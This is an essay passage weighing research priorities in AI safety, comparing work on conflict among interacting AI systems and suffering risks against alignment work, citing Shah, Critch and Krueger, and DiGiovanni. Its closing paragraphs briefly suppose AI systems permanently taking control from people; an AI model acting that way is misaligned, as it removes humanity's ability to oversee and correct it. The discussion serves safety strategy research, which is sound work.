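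A reader replied to Shah that parts of the agenda were also relevant to the failure he had in mind, an AI system that does not care about people. Much safety research assumed that people would supervise AI systems or help train them. Knowing when those people come to believe an AI system's commitments would then be useful regardless of one's views on suffering. Shah said he still would not recommend those parts because other work seemed decidedly more effective. But he rewrote his opinion so that it no longer implied the agenda was useless except for s-risks, and added that it might be quite important for strategy research. The reader had shown that the agenda was relevant on many moral views, but not that it should take priority over other work.

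The table leaves out the effect of alignment on suffering, which a suffering-focused researcher would most want to know. Successful alignment prevents some s-risks, while near misses could cause others. In the later debate about priorities, one participant claimed that safety researchers who cared only about s-risks would do much the same research as before. Another thought they would move closer to CLR's priorities, because conflict got far less attention elsewhere. A third wanted them to study approaches to alignment and favor those least likely to fail in a terrible way. So even among people who took s-risks very seriously, values alone did not determine whether to work on conflict or alignment, and neglect could still decide the choice.

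### A case that starts from extinction

Critch and Krueger reached a related conclusion without giving suffering any special weight. They wrote about human extinction because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad. Their argument starts by supposing that someone has learned how to delegate tasks effectively to a single powerful AI system. Outsiders will then want a share of control over it, and its creators may disagree about what to do with it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rival groups will try to build their own. A world with one powerful system and one person in charge therefore tends to become a world with many powerful systems and many people in charge.

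Critch and Krueger described two views on whether people can coordinate well enough not to need technical solutions in advance. Optimists can point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against ozone-damaging chemicals, which countries signed in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Pessimists can point to the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms interacted badly, or to the First World War, when generals had not adapted to their own weapons. Critch and Krueger did not try to decide which view was right, but concluded that it was wise to work on the problem in technical detail before the world became unstable enough to need the answers.

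This supports doing some research on interacting AI systems, but not necessarily more than on alignment, and Critch and Krueger did not argue for any ranking of their research directions. Research on interacting systems also covers more than conflict. For example, they worried about an economy of machines that no longer needs people and uses up what people need to live. Companies could create such an economy while trading peacefully. Someone who fears extinction has a reason to study how many AI systems interact, but much less reason to study threats to cause suffering.

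Critch took a firmer position in his ratings. About half of his motivation for writing them was concern that progress on alignment would not be enough to prevent existential catastrophes. He thought most contributions to alignment were unhelpful for preventing them, because they would speed up the release of powerful systems and leave less time for international treaties. This objection concerns the effects of alignment research, so it would stand even if hardly anyone did such research.

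Critics of the post answered that alignment has a direct benefit, since developers who control what their systems are trying to do are less likely to release systems that do what nobody wants. One reader asked why people should put all their hopes on alignment when the alternative was relatively neglected. The critic he was addressing replied that he wasn't recommending this, but wanted to know why the alternative would be much more important even before considering neglect. Critch answered that he assigned the largest share of his probability of existential failure to problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators. Anyone who shares that estimate has a strong reason to work on interacting systems even if the area isn't neglected, while the case for this work depends much more on neglect for people who reject the estimate.

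### Where suffering-focused values enter

The sizes of the two fields and the abilities of future AI systems are matters of fact, but how much they should matter to a researcher depends partly on that researcher's values.

| Premise | For someone mainly worried about extinction | For someone with suffering-focused values |
|---|---|---|
| Far fewer people work on conflict | A matter of fact, but work on cooperation in general counts too | The same facts, but threats to cause suffering are the relevant subject, and few people study them |
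| Easier gains remain | Other people will probably find many of them | Gains specific to such threats are more likely to remain |
| The shortage of people is not a bad sign | Needs some other explanation, such as the field being new | Different values explain part of the shortage |
| Nobody else will do the work in time | Depends on developers and AI systems | Depends on them too, but others have less reason to study such threats |
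| Conflict matters enough | Depends on how likely interacting systems are to cause extinction | Easier to accept, though alignment may also prevent suffering |

Someone unsure which moral view is right might still prioritize s-risks. DiGiovanni notes that people disagree about what makes a future good but mostly agree that severe suffering is bad, so reducing s-risks looks good on many views even if it is the top priority on few. The opposing argument is that preventing extinction gives humanity time to work out what matters, and people could then turn to suffering if it proves most important. DiGiovanni answers that in many futures with s-risks, people have already lost the ability to act on such conclusions. AI systems may have taken control, or civilizations may have settled too far apart to coordinate.

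That answer supports preventing s-risks more than it supports studying conflict. If the main danger is that AI systems permanently take control from people, alignment addresses it directly. DiGiovanni thinks working on s-risks could still be the better choice if they are easier to prevent than a loss of control, or if a particular researcher is better suited to the work.
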